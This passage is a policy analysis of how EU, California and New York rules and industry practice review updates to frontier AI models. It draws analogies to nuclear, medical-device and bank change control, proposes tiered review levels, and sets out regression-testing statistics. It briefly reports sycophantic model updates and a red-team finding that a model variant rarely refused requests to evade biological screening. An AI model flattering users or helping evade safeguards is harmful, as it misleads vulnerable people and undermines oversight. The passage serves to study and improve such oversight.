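Appendix 2 of the code reduces the work required for a model that is no more dangerous than one the company already understands. The company compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for less work on biological weapons risk but not on hacking risk.

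The comparison requires a "safe reference model". It must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that the AI Office has received. The company must know the model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as a reference without having had the assessment that the code now requires.

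Under Appendix 2.2, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- After looking for new risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any way for the harm to happen that is materially different from those for the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, give or take a negligible error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The benchmarks have to be at least state of the art.
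- The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has grown.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

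A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies in full, the company also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report or update the report every six months. The company must still justify the comparison to the AI Office, and a change that undermines its reasons for accepting the risks requires a full assessment.

These conditions suit an update that changes a model's tone without affecting its dangerous abilities. They are less effective when those abilities grow gradually. Suppose a model scores 60% on a virology benchmark and each of five updates adds two points. The fifth version scores only two points higher than the fourth but ten points higher than the original, which is hard to call minor. The code does not require the company to keep the same reference model, but it limits the problem by requiring each new reference model to have passed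 a full assessment.

### California's "substantially modified version"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, if the original training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update adds 4 × 10²⁴, the third update takes the total over the threshold, to 1.02 × 10²⁶.

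A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

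If the law covered an update like the October 2025 one to GPT-5 Instant, a report as late as OpenAI's addendum would break it.

SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a modified model but does not prescribe any test for it. The published summaries cover only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for. But a large developer must also comply with its framework, so if it has promised to test major updates, skipping the tests is a violation.

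SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide when a modified model needs one, and the penalty section does not apply to them. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

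It is also unclear when a trial counts as a deployment. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an A/B test is mainly evaluation and that no report is due until the test ends, though this argument weakens as more people receive the update.

### New York's version

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that largely replaced it. The original act did not require a transparency report. The amendment added this requirement, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces to California's law.

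The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording on "a substantially modified version" and also leaves the term undefined. New York requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the decision, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" the decision. A company that wrote only that it considers all relevant factors would find that description harder to defend in New York.

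New York's penalties are also higher. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. More importantly for updates, the law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and could presumably define "substantially modified" for everyone.

New York is still building up its enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office had made its first full-time hire by September 21 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration for large developers on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The statute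 requires developers to register their owners, addresses and contacts, but not their models, so registration alone won't show which models have changed.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

### Three changes made today

Suppose that on December 5, 2026, a large developer changes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It first released the model in Europe in 2026 and has signed the code. New York's law requires nothing until January 1, 2027. From then on, the result in New York should be the same as in California, unless the new office adopts its own definition.

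| Change | European Union | California | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personality update like GPT-4o's | Probably no full assessment before release; the change goes into the next six-month report | Probably no report | Whether flattery is a systemic risk; whether "substantially" covers personality |
| A much more capable model under an old name | Full assessment and a new or updated Model Report before release | Report by the time of release | How large the gain must be |
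| A system prompt edit | Usually nothing until the next report | Almost certainly no report | Whether a prompt is part of the "model" |

The personality update is the most difficult case in Europe. Post-training has changed the model's propensities, perhaps a great deal, but the company needs a new assessment only if the change undermines its reasons for accepting *systemic* risks. Under the code, every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and a chatbot that praises a bad business plan fits this definition poorly.

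Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions public mental health as an example. A regulator could argue that a sycophantic update poses such a risk, since it can reach hundreds of millions of people. The company would answer that a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that much weaker chatbots also flatter people. The company's argument seems slightly stronger under the current text, though a court could reject it.

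The code is more likely to apply after someone has been hurt. A signatory that learns its model was involved in serious harm to a person's mental health must report it within 15 days, or within 10 if the person died. Such an incident may also be a reason to update the Model Report. If the GPT-4o episode were repeated, these steps would come too late to stop the release.

California's law covers catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident, about the same as in OpenAI's framework. A developer could therefore reasonably define "substantially modified" to exclude changes in tone, though an ordinary reader might well apply the term to a model with a new personality. A developer whose definition includes such changes must publish a report.

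The more capable model is a much easier case, because keeping the old name does not affect its legal status. If it comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model under the Commission's guidelines. If it comes from the old run, the company has deliberately and materially changed the model's capabilities, and its old reasons for accepting the risks very likely no longer hold. In California it is either a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A developer could dispute a small gain in capability, but it would be hard to dispute one that it is advertising to customers.

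The size of a system prompt edit is a poor guide to what the rules require. The Model Report must contain the prompt, so any edit makes the report out of date, but the company does not have to update it immediately for that reason alone. If an edit made a model behave as Grok did in July 2025, the change in the model's propensities could be material. The company would then have needed a full assessment before release, provided that the edit was a "deliberate change to a model". Grok's old instructions came back through an update to other code, so xAI could have argued that it never deliberately changed them.

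California's SB 53 gives less reason to count a prompt change as a modification. Its examples of modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which change the model's weights. The law defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", which is broad enough that a prosecutor could argue it includes the prompt, but that reading would be strained.

### Who should decide what is substantial

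Flexible wording is reasonable because legislators would struggle to write a list of changes that stayed sensible for long. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all dropped triggers based on effective compute from their policies within a few years. A law that required a report for any new weights would produce many reports on harmless updates but would not cover a dangerous change to a prompt. The developer also knows far more about an update than a regulator does, at least on the day of release.

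California also requires a large developer to publish its method for deciding as part of a framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties if the developer does not follow it. The developer may not make materially misleading statements about how it follows the framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must count as a substantial modification. Suppose one company counts any new weights, makes 20 such updates in a year and publishes 19 reports. Another counts only models with new names, has five and reports on all of them. The first company has told the public much more but faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has complied in full. This gives companies a reason to define the term narrowly.

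A developer that defines "substantially modified" narrowly also decides when the definition applies, and outsiders often can't see the updates it excludes. The legislature was aware of this kind of problem and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, and to consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered. The list of definitions to review does not include "substantially modified."

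The European code handles this somewhat better. A signatory also makes the first judgment, but it must have reasonable grounds and state in advance what would prove its reasoning wrong. It must also keep a record of its key decisions, which the AI Office can request. All this depends on the AI Office making that request, and the public may never see what the signatory provides.

A modest minimum reporting requirement would remove much of the incentive for developers to classify updates as not substantial. New York's office could, for example, require a one-page notice whenever a developer replaces the weights of a frontier model in public use, and let the developer judge which updates need a full report. The notice would take little effort to prepare, and it would give regulators a list of the updates that the developer had decided were not substantial.

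## Deciding how much review each change needs

Laws and company policies mostly leave developers to judge which updates matter. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has tried to make that judgment more systematic. Its researchers reviewed 143 changelog entries that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and matched each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and code of practice. According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

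### What the 61.1% means

The researchers classified what each update might do, but did not measure harm. An update could count toward the 61.1% because it added a feature, made a model more capable or brought it to more people. One example is the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones, although running on a different phone does not make a model more dangerous. The figure is therefore a rough guide to how many updates deserve a closer look, and does not show that three in five made anything worse.

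The study found that, on average, updated models were 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their initial release.

The 4.8% also needs careful interpretation, because companies use changelogs mainly to tell customers about features and can improve a model's safety as part of a larger update. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 143 entries, so the researchers presumably counted something slightly different, such as separate updates within one entry. They also couldn't classify changes that companies left out of their changelogs.

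The Future Society proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or extend it to new platforms. Besides the iPhone app, its examples are a longer output limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search in Mistral's Le Chat. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could get a simpler assessment or none. The Future Society also wants to encourage safety improvements and recommends standard documentation for every change.

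If all of the 61.1% needed a comprehensive assessment, the five developers would have had to do about 87 in 16 months, or slightly more than one each per month. The European code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks, so each developer would have been testing almost continuously.

The exemption for minor improvements is a more serious problem. The article uses the GPT-4o rollback to show why updates need oversight, but OpenAI had announced that update as a modest improvement in memory, science and math. Someone who relied on the announcement to classify the update could easily have exempted it.

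Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and banks have been sorting changes for much longer, and each does it differently.

### Nuclear plants: eight reasons to ask first

American nuclear plants follow 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, which is available in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A plant may change its equipment or procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change leaves its technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the plant needs a license amendment first. The table groups the criteria and gives a comparable question for an AI model.

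| The change to the plant would... | Comparable question about an AI model |
|---|---|
| cause more than a minimal increase in how often a known accident or malfunction happens | Will the model fail more often on things the company already tests? |
| cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a known accident or malfunction | Will the same failure do more damage, for example because the model can now send emails? |
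| make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result | Could the model fail in a way that no current test covers? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Does the change weaken a filter or other safeguard? |
| depart from the method of safety analysis in the plant's safety report | Has the company dropped or changed a test? |

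The question about new types of failure is the most useful one for AI. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings, but its deployment process had no test for sycophancy. An honest answer would have been that the model could fail in a way no test covered, which would have been a reason for more review even though the update did well on the existing tests.

Like AI developers, nuclear plant operators judge their own changes first, but they must write down why a change did not need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They must also send the NRC a summary of these evaluations at least every 24 months, so the regulator learns about changes it was not asked to approve. The NRC's guide for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), treats whether a change needs a written evaluation and whether it needs approval as separate questions. An AI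 company could likewise require a short written reason for every change that gets little review.

The NRC adopted the present criteria in 1999 because plants were applying the earlier ones inconsistently, but there is still room for argument over what "minimal" means. On July 1, 2026, the commission proposed a large revision of its reactor rules (NRC, 2026). *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let plants use calculated risks, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change had not made an accident or malfunction more than minimally more likely. Plants would still have to maintain their safety margins and backup protections.

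AI developers have no agreed equivalent of core damage frequency, and nothing like a nuclear plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant's important systems and the accidents that engineers have analyzed. An engineer who replaces a valve can trace which systems depend on it, but nobody can reliably trace which of a model's behaviors depend on the weights that an update changes.

### Medical devices: plans approved in advance

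The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer compares a device with one already on the market. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) helps manufacturers decide whether a modified device needs a new 510(k). The legal test is whether the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The word "could" means a manufacturer can't wait for evidence of harm.

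The August 2016 draft of this guidance turned the test into a flowchart. The trade magazine MPO quotes two of the flowchart's questions: whether the change requires a new measure to control a serious hazard, and whether it could significantly affect how the device works for patients.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) explained that under the draft, manufacturers normally had to compare a changed device with the one in the most recently cleared 510(k), not with a later version that was never submitted for clearance. In older guidance, the FDA had already applied the legal test to "the sum of the incremental changes", so a manufacturer could make small changes without a submission only until together they became significant.

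Manufacturers expect to keep retraining the AI in medical devices, which created a further problem. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve "predetermined change control plans". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application for each one.

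This kind of plan would have suited the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic intended to narrow after launch. Reviewers could have agreed at launch on a set of dangerous requests the filters had to keep blocking and on how many harmless requests they should let through. An engineer could then have released any adjustment that met both targets.

Such plans are harder to write for changes to a chatbot's personality. According to Healthcare Dive, changes under an FDA plan must stay within the device's intended use. Software that looks for tumors in scans has a fairly clear intended use. People use ChatGPT to fix code, write speeches and talk about their divorces, so the same requirement would rule out very few changes.

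### Banks: numerical thresholds

Large European banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. These estimates feed into a total called risk-weighted exposure, which determines how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. A bank can therefore look safer and hold less capital by changing its model.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts model changes partly by how much they reduce this total. Some kinds of change go into a higher category regardless of their numerical effect.

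| Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A decrease of 1.5% for the whole bank, or of 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get permission first |
| A smaller decrease, but at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months ahead |
| Anything less | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

For example, a bank might have €200 billion of risk-weighted exposure, of which its mortgage model covers €20 billion. If a new version of the model lowers the €20 billion to €18.4 billion, the decrease is 8% for the mortgages and 0.8% for the bank as a whole, so the bank has to give two months' notice. If the new version lowers the figure to €16.8 billion, the decreases are 16% and 1.6%, and the bank needs permission.

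The two percentages measure different things, and both matter for AI because a model's behavior can change greatly for a few users or slightly for hundreds of millions.

Banks may not split one material change into several smaller ones. Without that rule, a bank could cut the exposure for its mortgages by 9% and then by another 9%. Each cut would need only notice, but together they would lower it by about 17%, which needs permission. If a bank is unsure which category a change falls into, it has to use the highest category that might apply.

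The system has proved slow. Requests for approval had strained supervisors, delayed improvements to the banks' models, and left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had spotted themselves. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (March 2026) therefore proposes to classify fewer changes as material. The Commission still has to endorse the draft.

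Under the draft, a numerical threshold would determine whether approval is needed for more types of change, but the most fundamental changes would need approval whether or not they crossed it. For instance, a bank that replaced a simple linear model with a neural network would need permission even if its capital requirement barely changed.

The EBA would also require a bank to notify its supervisor before lowering a test's pass mark or removing a test without replacing it. The bank could report a stricter test after introducing it. AI companies could copy this rule almost word for word, because relaxing a test is an easy way to get an update through review.

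### Small training changes with broad effects

All of these systems rely on people being able to predict roughly what a change will affect, which is much harder with a language model. The GPT-4o update and Owain Evans's experiment with insecure code both showed that training can have effects far outside its purpose. The purpose of a training change and the amount of computing power it uses are therefore poor guides to how much review it needs.

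The bank thresholds are especially hard to transfer. A bank can run the same loans through its old and new models and calculate the difference, but an AI developer can test only a sample of possible conversations and has no single number that sums up the result. An average can also stay the same while the model gets much worse for a small group, such as people with eating disorders. A good score is therefore a weak reason to review an update less, though a bad score is still a good reason to review it more thoroughly.

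It makes more sense to start with which part of the service changed, since the company knows this without running tests. New weights can affect every answer. Engineers can undo prompt edits in minutes, and these edits usually have narrower effects, though the Grok incidents show that there are exceptions.

### A rule with four review levels

The table shows one way for a company to combine these ideas. The levels and cutoffs are illustrative.

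| Review level | What happens before release | Changes that start here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record only | An entry in the change record; a second person confirms that the meaning is the same | Corrections that should not affect behavior |
| 2. Short test set | Automated tests of sycophancy, crisis conversations, refusals and ordinary usefulness | Edits to prompts, routing, filters, settings and serving software |
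| 3. Full behavior review | All behavior tests, long simulated conversations, and expert testers who can block the release | New weights, or one model taking over from another |
| 4. Full capability and behavior review | Everything in level 3, plus tests for dangerous capabilities and, where needed, red teaming | A model from a new pre-training run, or training meant to make a model much more capable |

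The company then checks whether anything else about the change requires a higher level:

- Users reached and ease of reversal: at least level 3 if the change would reach more than 5% of users before the company could notice a fault and reverse it. A company can avoid this by releasing the change gradually.
- Vulnerable uses: at least level 3 if the company intends to change how the model answers children, people in crisis or people with medical questions.
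- New tools or permissions: at least level 3, and level 4 if the model can now take actions such as spending money without a person's approval.
- Weakened safeguards: at least level 3, and level 4 if the company's safety framework requires the safeguard. Dropping a test or lowering its pass mark counts as weakening a safeguard.
- Total change: a level 4 review of the current model at least every six months, or sooner if its scores have moved too far from those of the last version that had one. Small fixes don't have to wait for this review.

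When a change's factors call for different levels of review, the highest one applies. A points system would let a company offset a weakened safeguard with an easy rollback, even though it might look more precise. The number of users and the difficulty of reversal never lead to level 4 by themselves, because level 4 testing, such as a biology test, wouldn't help someone who got bad advice about their medication.

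A change of unknown effect moves up one level until the company has tested it, following the rule for banks when they are in doubt. If a prompt edit does well on the short test set, it can return to level 2. A retrained model can return from level 4 to level 3 after automated capability tests, but it can't go lower, because the tests may not cover the behavior that changed. The kind of change alone triggers these quick tests, which avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule for incremental updates.

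The company would classify its own changes, and a team with a deadline will tend to find reasons to choose level 2. A written reason for each decision makes that easier to spot. Someone outside the product team could also reclassify a random sample of the level 1 and level 2 changes every quarter without seeing the original answers.

### Six changes classified

| Change | Starting level | What moves it | Result |
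|---|---|---|---|
| Typing-error fix in a prompt | 1 | Nothing, if the meaning is the same | Level 1 |
| New tone instruction | 2 | Unknown effect: level 3 until tested | Level 2 if it passes and the company releases it gradually |
| New reward signal | 3 | Unknown effect: level 4 until tested | Level 3 if abilities have not grown much |
| Compressed model | 3 | Nothing, if it is a reviewed model that the company now stores less precisely | Level 3 |
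| Swap of the default model | 3 | Level 4 if the new default has never had a full review | Usually level 3 |
| Emergency rollback | 3 | Exception for restoring a reviewed version during an emergency | Level 1 before release, more review afterwards |

The typing-error fix is easy to classify unless the error changed what the prompt meant. Correcting "do now give medical advice" to "do not give medical advice" changes how the model answers medical questions, so the edit belongs in level 3. A second person therefore has to read even the smallest edits.

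The tone instruction needs broader testing than its purpose suggests. Anthropic's instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's answers passed weeks of tests that turned out to be too narrow. An instruction about tone can also weaken a safeguard. The line saying Grok was not afraid to offend people loosened a restraint on what the bot would write, so a reviewer should have treated it as a weakened safeguard and put it in level 3.

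The GPT-4o update most closely matches a new reward signal. At level 3, OpenAI would have had to test for sycophancy, and its expert testers could have stopped the release. The company would also have had to review the final combined model, because reviewing each change separately failed in April 2025. The automated capability tests would probably have shown that the update did not need a laboratory study.

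Companies can make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, which means storing its weights less precisely. This is unlikely to give the model dangerous abilities, but it may remove some of its good behavior, perhaps in rare conversations that hardly affect its average score. If a company compresses every new model by the same method, it could borrow the FDA's idea and write a plan with fixed tests and pass marks. Later models that met them would need only level 2. A small model trained to imitate a stronger one may become more capable than the small model it replaces, so it would start at level 3 and move to level 4 until tested.

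If both models in a default swap have already passed a full review, the company can reuse those results and concentrate on the conversations the new model will take over, including ones already under way. It should also look for tasks the old model did better, because better overall results, like those DeepSeek reported for V4.1 Flash, wouldn't help a developer whose product depended on one of those tasks.

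The emergency rollback gets the lightest review before release because the company already has evidence that the current version is causing harm. The FDA's 2016 draft contained a similar exception. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a software change that only returned a device to its last cleared specifications would most likely not need a new submission.

Restoring an old model can still cause problems, because the prompt and tools around it may have changed and it may lack a safety fix made in the meantime. GPT-4o's restored version had a milder form of the fault that prompted the rollback. The company should therefore run the short test set within a day and, if the old version is staying, complete a level 3 review within about two weeks. The system prompt edit that OpenAI made on the Sunday night before its rollback would not qualify for the exception,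 because it was a new instruction. It would have needed the short test set first, which should take hours at most.

### When a safety fix can't wait

Reviewing a safety fix can do harm, because users keep the worse version until the review ends. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile.

A fix would prevent 1,000 bad answers a day, and a full behavior review takes a week. Waiting for the review therefore costs 7,000 bad answers. There is a 5% chance that the fix has a hidden fault, which would cause 20,000 bad answers a day for the four days it took to find and reverse it. The review would catch half of such faults. On average, it prevents

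0.05 × 0.5 × 80,000 = 2,000 bad answers.

Waiting for the full review does more harm than good here. A short test set is much better. It delays the fix by four hours, which allows about 170 bad answers, but it prevents 1,200 if it catches 30% of such faults. The company should run the short tests, release the fix and finish the full review afterwards.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of a fault. At 20%, the full review would prevent 8,000 bad answers and be worth the wait. It would also be worth the wait for an update that only makes the model friendlier, because a week's delay would matter little to users. The calculation counts all bad answers equally, although encouraging someone to stop taking medication is much more harmful than praising a silly business idea.

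A company can often avoid choosing between a quick fix and a full review by first adding a filter or prompt instruction, then retraining the model and reviewing the new version at the normal pace. RAPS reported that the FDA's 2016 draft guidance treated cybersecurity updates as minor only if they did not affect other aspects of the device. A narrow filter may nearly meet that condition, but a retrained model almost never will.

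The Future Society is right to encourage safety improvements, but developers still need to test them because safety fixes can go wrong like any other update. In July 2024, an update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. OpenAI's May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant greatly improved one safety score while another got slightly worse, though perhaps only by chance.

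Too much review causes problems for ordinary updates as well. Developers who have to wait weeks for each release may combine many changes into one, which makes a fault harder to trace. They may also understate the size of their changes. The strain on European bank supervisors is a useful warning for AI companies, whose expert testers are scarce too. If testers spend their time reviewing corrections to typing errors, they will have less time to review a new reward signal.

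Still, for changes that affect personality, too little review is probably a greater danger than too much. Their benefits can usually wait a week, and the damage can spread to hundreds of millions of people before anyone is sure what is wrong. Companies would also be tempted to misuse a fast path for safety fixes, because almost any update improves some safety score. A fix should qualify only when the company can document harm that is happening now and a named person outside the product team approves the exception. The company should also set a deadline for the remaining review and withdraw the fix if it misses the deadline without a fresh approval.

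## Testing an update against the version it replaces

Once a company has chosen a review level, it needs something to compare the results with. A new version that gives acceptable answers to 97% of a set of prompts about self-harm is better than an old version that scored 94% and worse than one that scored 99%. Engineers call it a regression when the new version does worse than the old one.

### Setting up the comparison

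People who want to release an update and have just seen a bad score will find reasons why the score doesn't matter. The company should therefore settle as much as it can before anyone runs a test:

1. Fix the comparison version. This is normally the exact snapshot people are using, with its prompt, filters and settings. The company should run it again next to the new version and not copy its scores from an old report. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, so scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones.
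2. Choose the tests. Some follow from the change. An update to memory, for instance, calls for conversations in which the model remembers things about the user. Others come from past failures, whatever the update is for. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds.
3. Set the largest acceptable regression for each test.
4. Test the combined update, in the form that users will receive.
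5. Name the person who may accept a failed result, and record that person's reasons. It should not be someone whose job depends on the release date.

A small test rarely finds a statistically significant difference between the versions. If a company skips the third step and treats "no significant difference" as a pass, an update is therefore more likely to pass the less the company tests it.

Suppose the old version fails 10 of 500 prompts and the new one fails 15. The increase is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to +2.9 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but if the company had set a limit of one point on the increase, the update has not passed, because the true increase could be almost three. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

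### Why separate tests miss interactions

Two changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model gives bad advice in 2% of conversations about people's plans. Better memory alone leaves the figure at 2%, and a warmer tone alone raises it to 2.5%. An engineer who adds the two effects will expect 2.5% from the combination, but the real figure might be 6%, because a warm model that remembers how excited someone has been about quitting their job has much more to encourage. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this, because no test conversation would have included both changes.

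Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Five changes allow 32 combinations, counting the version with none of them, and ten allow 1,024. The company will release only one combination, so it can test that one. If it fails, the engineers can remove one change at a time and repeat the test to look for the cause.

An update's safeguards also need to be tested against those of the version it replaces. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of one OpenAI model that had the same weights but different safeguards. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, switched to a variant without the separate biology classifiers and asked for help evading screening. An early variant rarely refused, unlike GPT-6 Astra under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused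 every request.

Reviewers need to test both the complete service and the model alone. The variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the complete service would have found nothing wrong, although one of its two layers of protection was nearly missing. Testing only the model would have made the service look more dangerous than it was.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

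Most answers from a deployed model are acceptable, so reviewers are usually looking for a small change in a small number. Suppose the old version fails 2% of prompts and the company wants to know if the new one fails 3%. It chooses the usual 5% significance threshold, applied to differences in either direction (two-sided), and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real increase from 2% to 3% four times out of five. The number of prompts for each version is then

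n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two failure rates vary by chance. The formula then divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so smaller regressions take many more prompts to detect. Detecting an increase from 2% to 5% takes about 590 prompts per version, while detecting one from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800.

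With 3,800 prompts, the company should expect about 76 failures from the old version and 114 from the new one. With 500 prompts, it should expect 10 and 15, and would miss the increase about five times out of six.

The 3,800 prompts have to be independent. Asking 380 questions ten times each also produces 3,800 answers, but a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, these 3,800 answers contain about as much information as 690 answers to separate questions.

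A company can use fewer prompts if it gives both versions the same ones and counts only those on which the results differ. Suppose both versions fail on 1.5% of prompts, only the old one fails on another 0.5%, and only the new one fails on another 1.5%. The old version's failure rate is then 2% and the new version's is 3%, and about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect the difference.

Real safety tests may be much smaller than this. OpenAI's card for the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the number of prompts in its safety tests, but the extremism scores suggest a set of 53. Across six models, every score is 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which is what three, four and five failures out of 53 would produce. If the set is that small, it can reliably detect an increase from a 6% failure rate only if the rate reaches about 25%. OpenAI found no significant difference between the new Sol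 (0.906) and the model it replaced (0.943), but a test of this size could easily miss a regression that mattered.

### Small regressions that add up

Small regressions and small gains in capability add up if reviewers compare each update only with the one before. If reviewers allow each update to add one percentage point to the failure rate, ten updates can raise it from 2% to 12%.

The company therefore also needs to compare each update with a fixed older version and limit the total increase. If that limit is two points, the third of these updates fails. The company still needs the comparison with the current version, because it measures what users are about to lose. The company also has to keep the older version working so that it can run new tests on it.

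If a later version does much better than the reference, the company should probably make it the new reference. Otherwise the next few updates could undo the whole improvement without breaching the limit. The company shouldn't adopt a worse version as the reference merely because time has passed.

The August card contains a possible example of gradual decline. In a test that combines text with hateful images, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.6% after the May update, 0.8% after the June update and 1.4% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. The last increase was not statistically significant, but the final share is seven times the first.

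Some of this may be chance. Five equally good models would score in this exact order only once in 120 times, but the card has 15 tests with results for all five, so there is about a 12% chance that at least one test would show such a decline. A larger version of the test would be worth running on the oldest and newest models, but a company that only compares neighboring versions would have no reason to run it.

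### The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan were to get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that week. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised shorter, more factually reliable answers with less unnecessary formatting.

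OpenAI repeated most of its usual tests, including those for disallowed content, jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors, and dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. For the first time, it also published tests of how its models treat teenagers. For disallowed content and mental health, it compared the new models with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the version that ChatGPT users had until then.

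OpenAI left out a few capability tests. One was a biology test for the Critical threshold. It could not have affected the result, because OpenAI decides by a majority of three tests and the model had already scored below the threshold on the other two. OpenAI also skipped the tests for speeding up AI research, because the new Sol had similar abilities to the July version.

The cyber results come from near-final checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved shortly before training ended. OpenAI justified this by saying that it added no new training meant to improve hacking after those checkpoints. This reason is weaker than the one it gave for skipping the biology test, because training can have unintended effects.

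The most worrying result came from long conversations in which OpenAI had another AI play a user with mental health problems and adapt to what the model said. These simulations count every message in which the model breaks the rules, while OpenAI's standard tests judge only the final answer in a fixed dialogue. The table gives the share of acceptable responses, so higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
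|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, teenage users | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Self-harm, long simulation | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance, long simulation | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Mental health, long simulation | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

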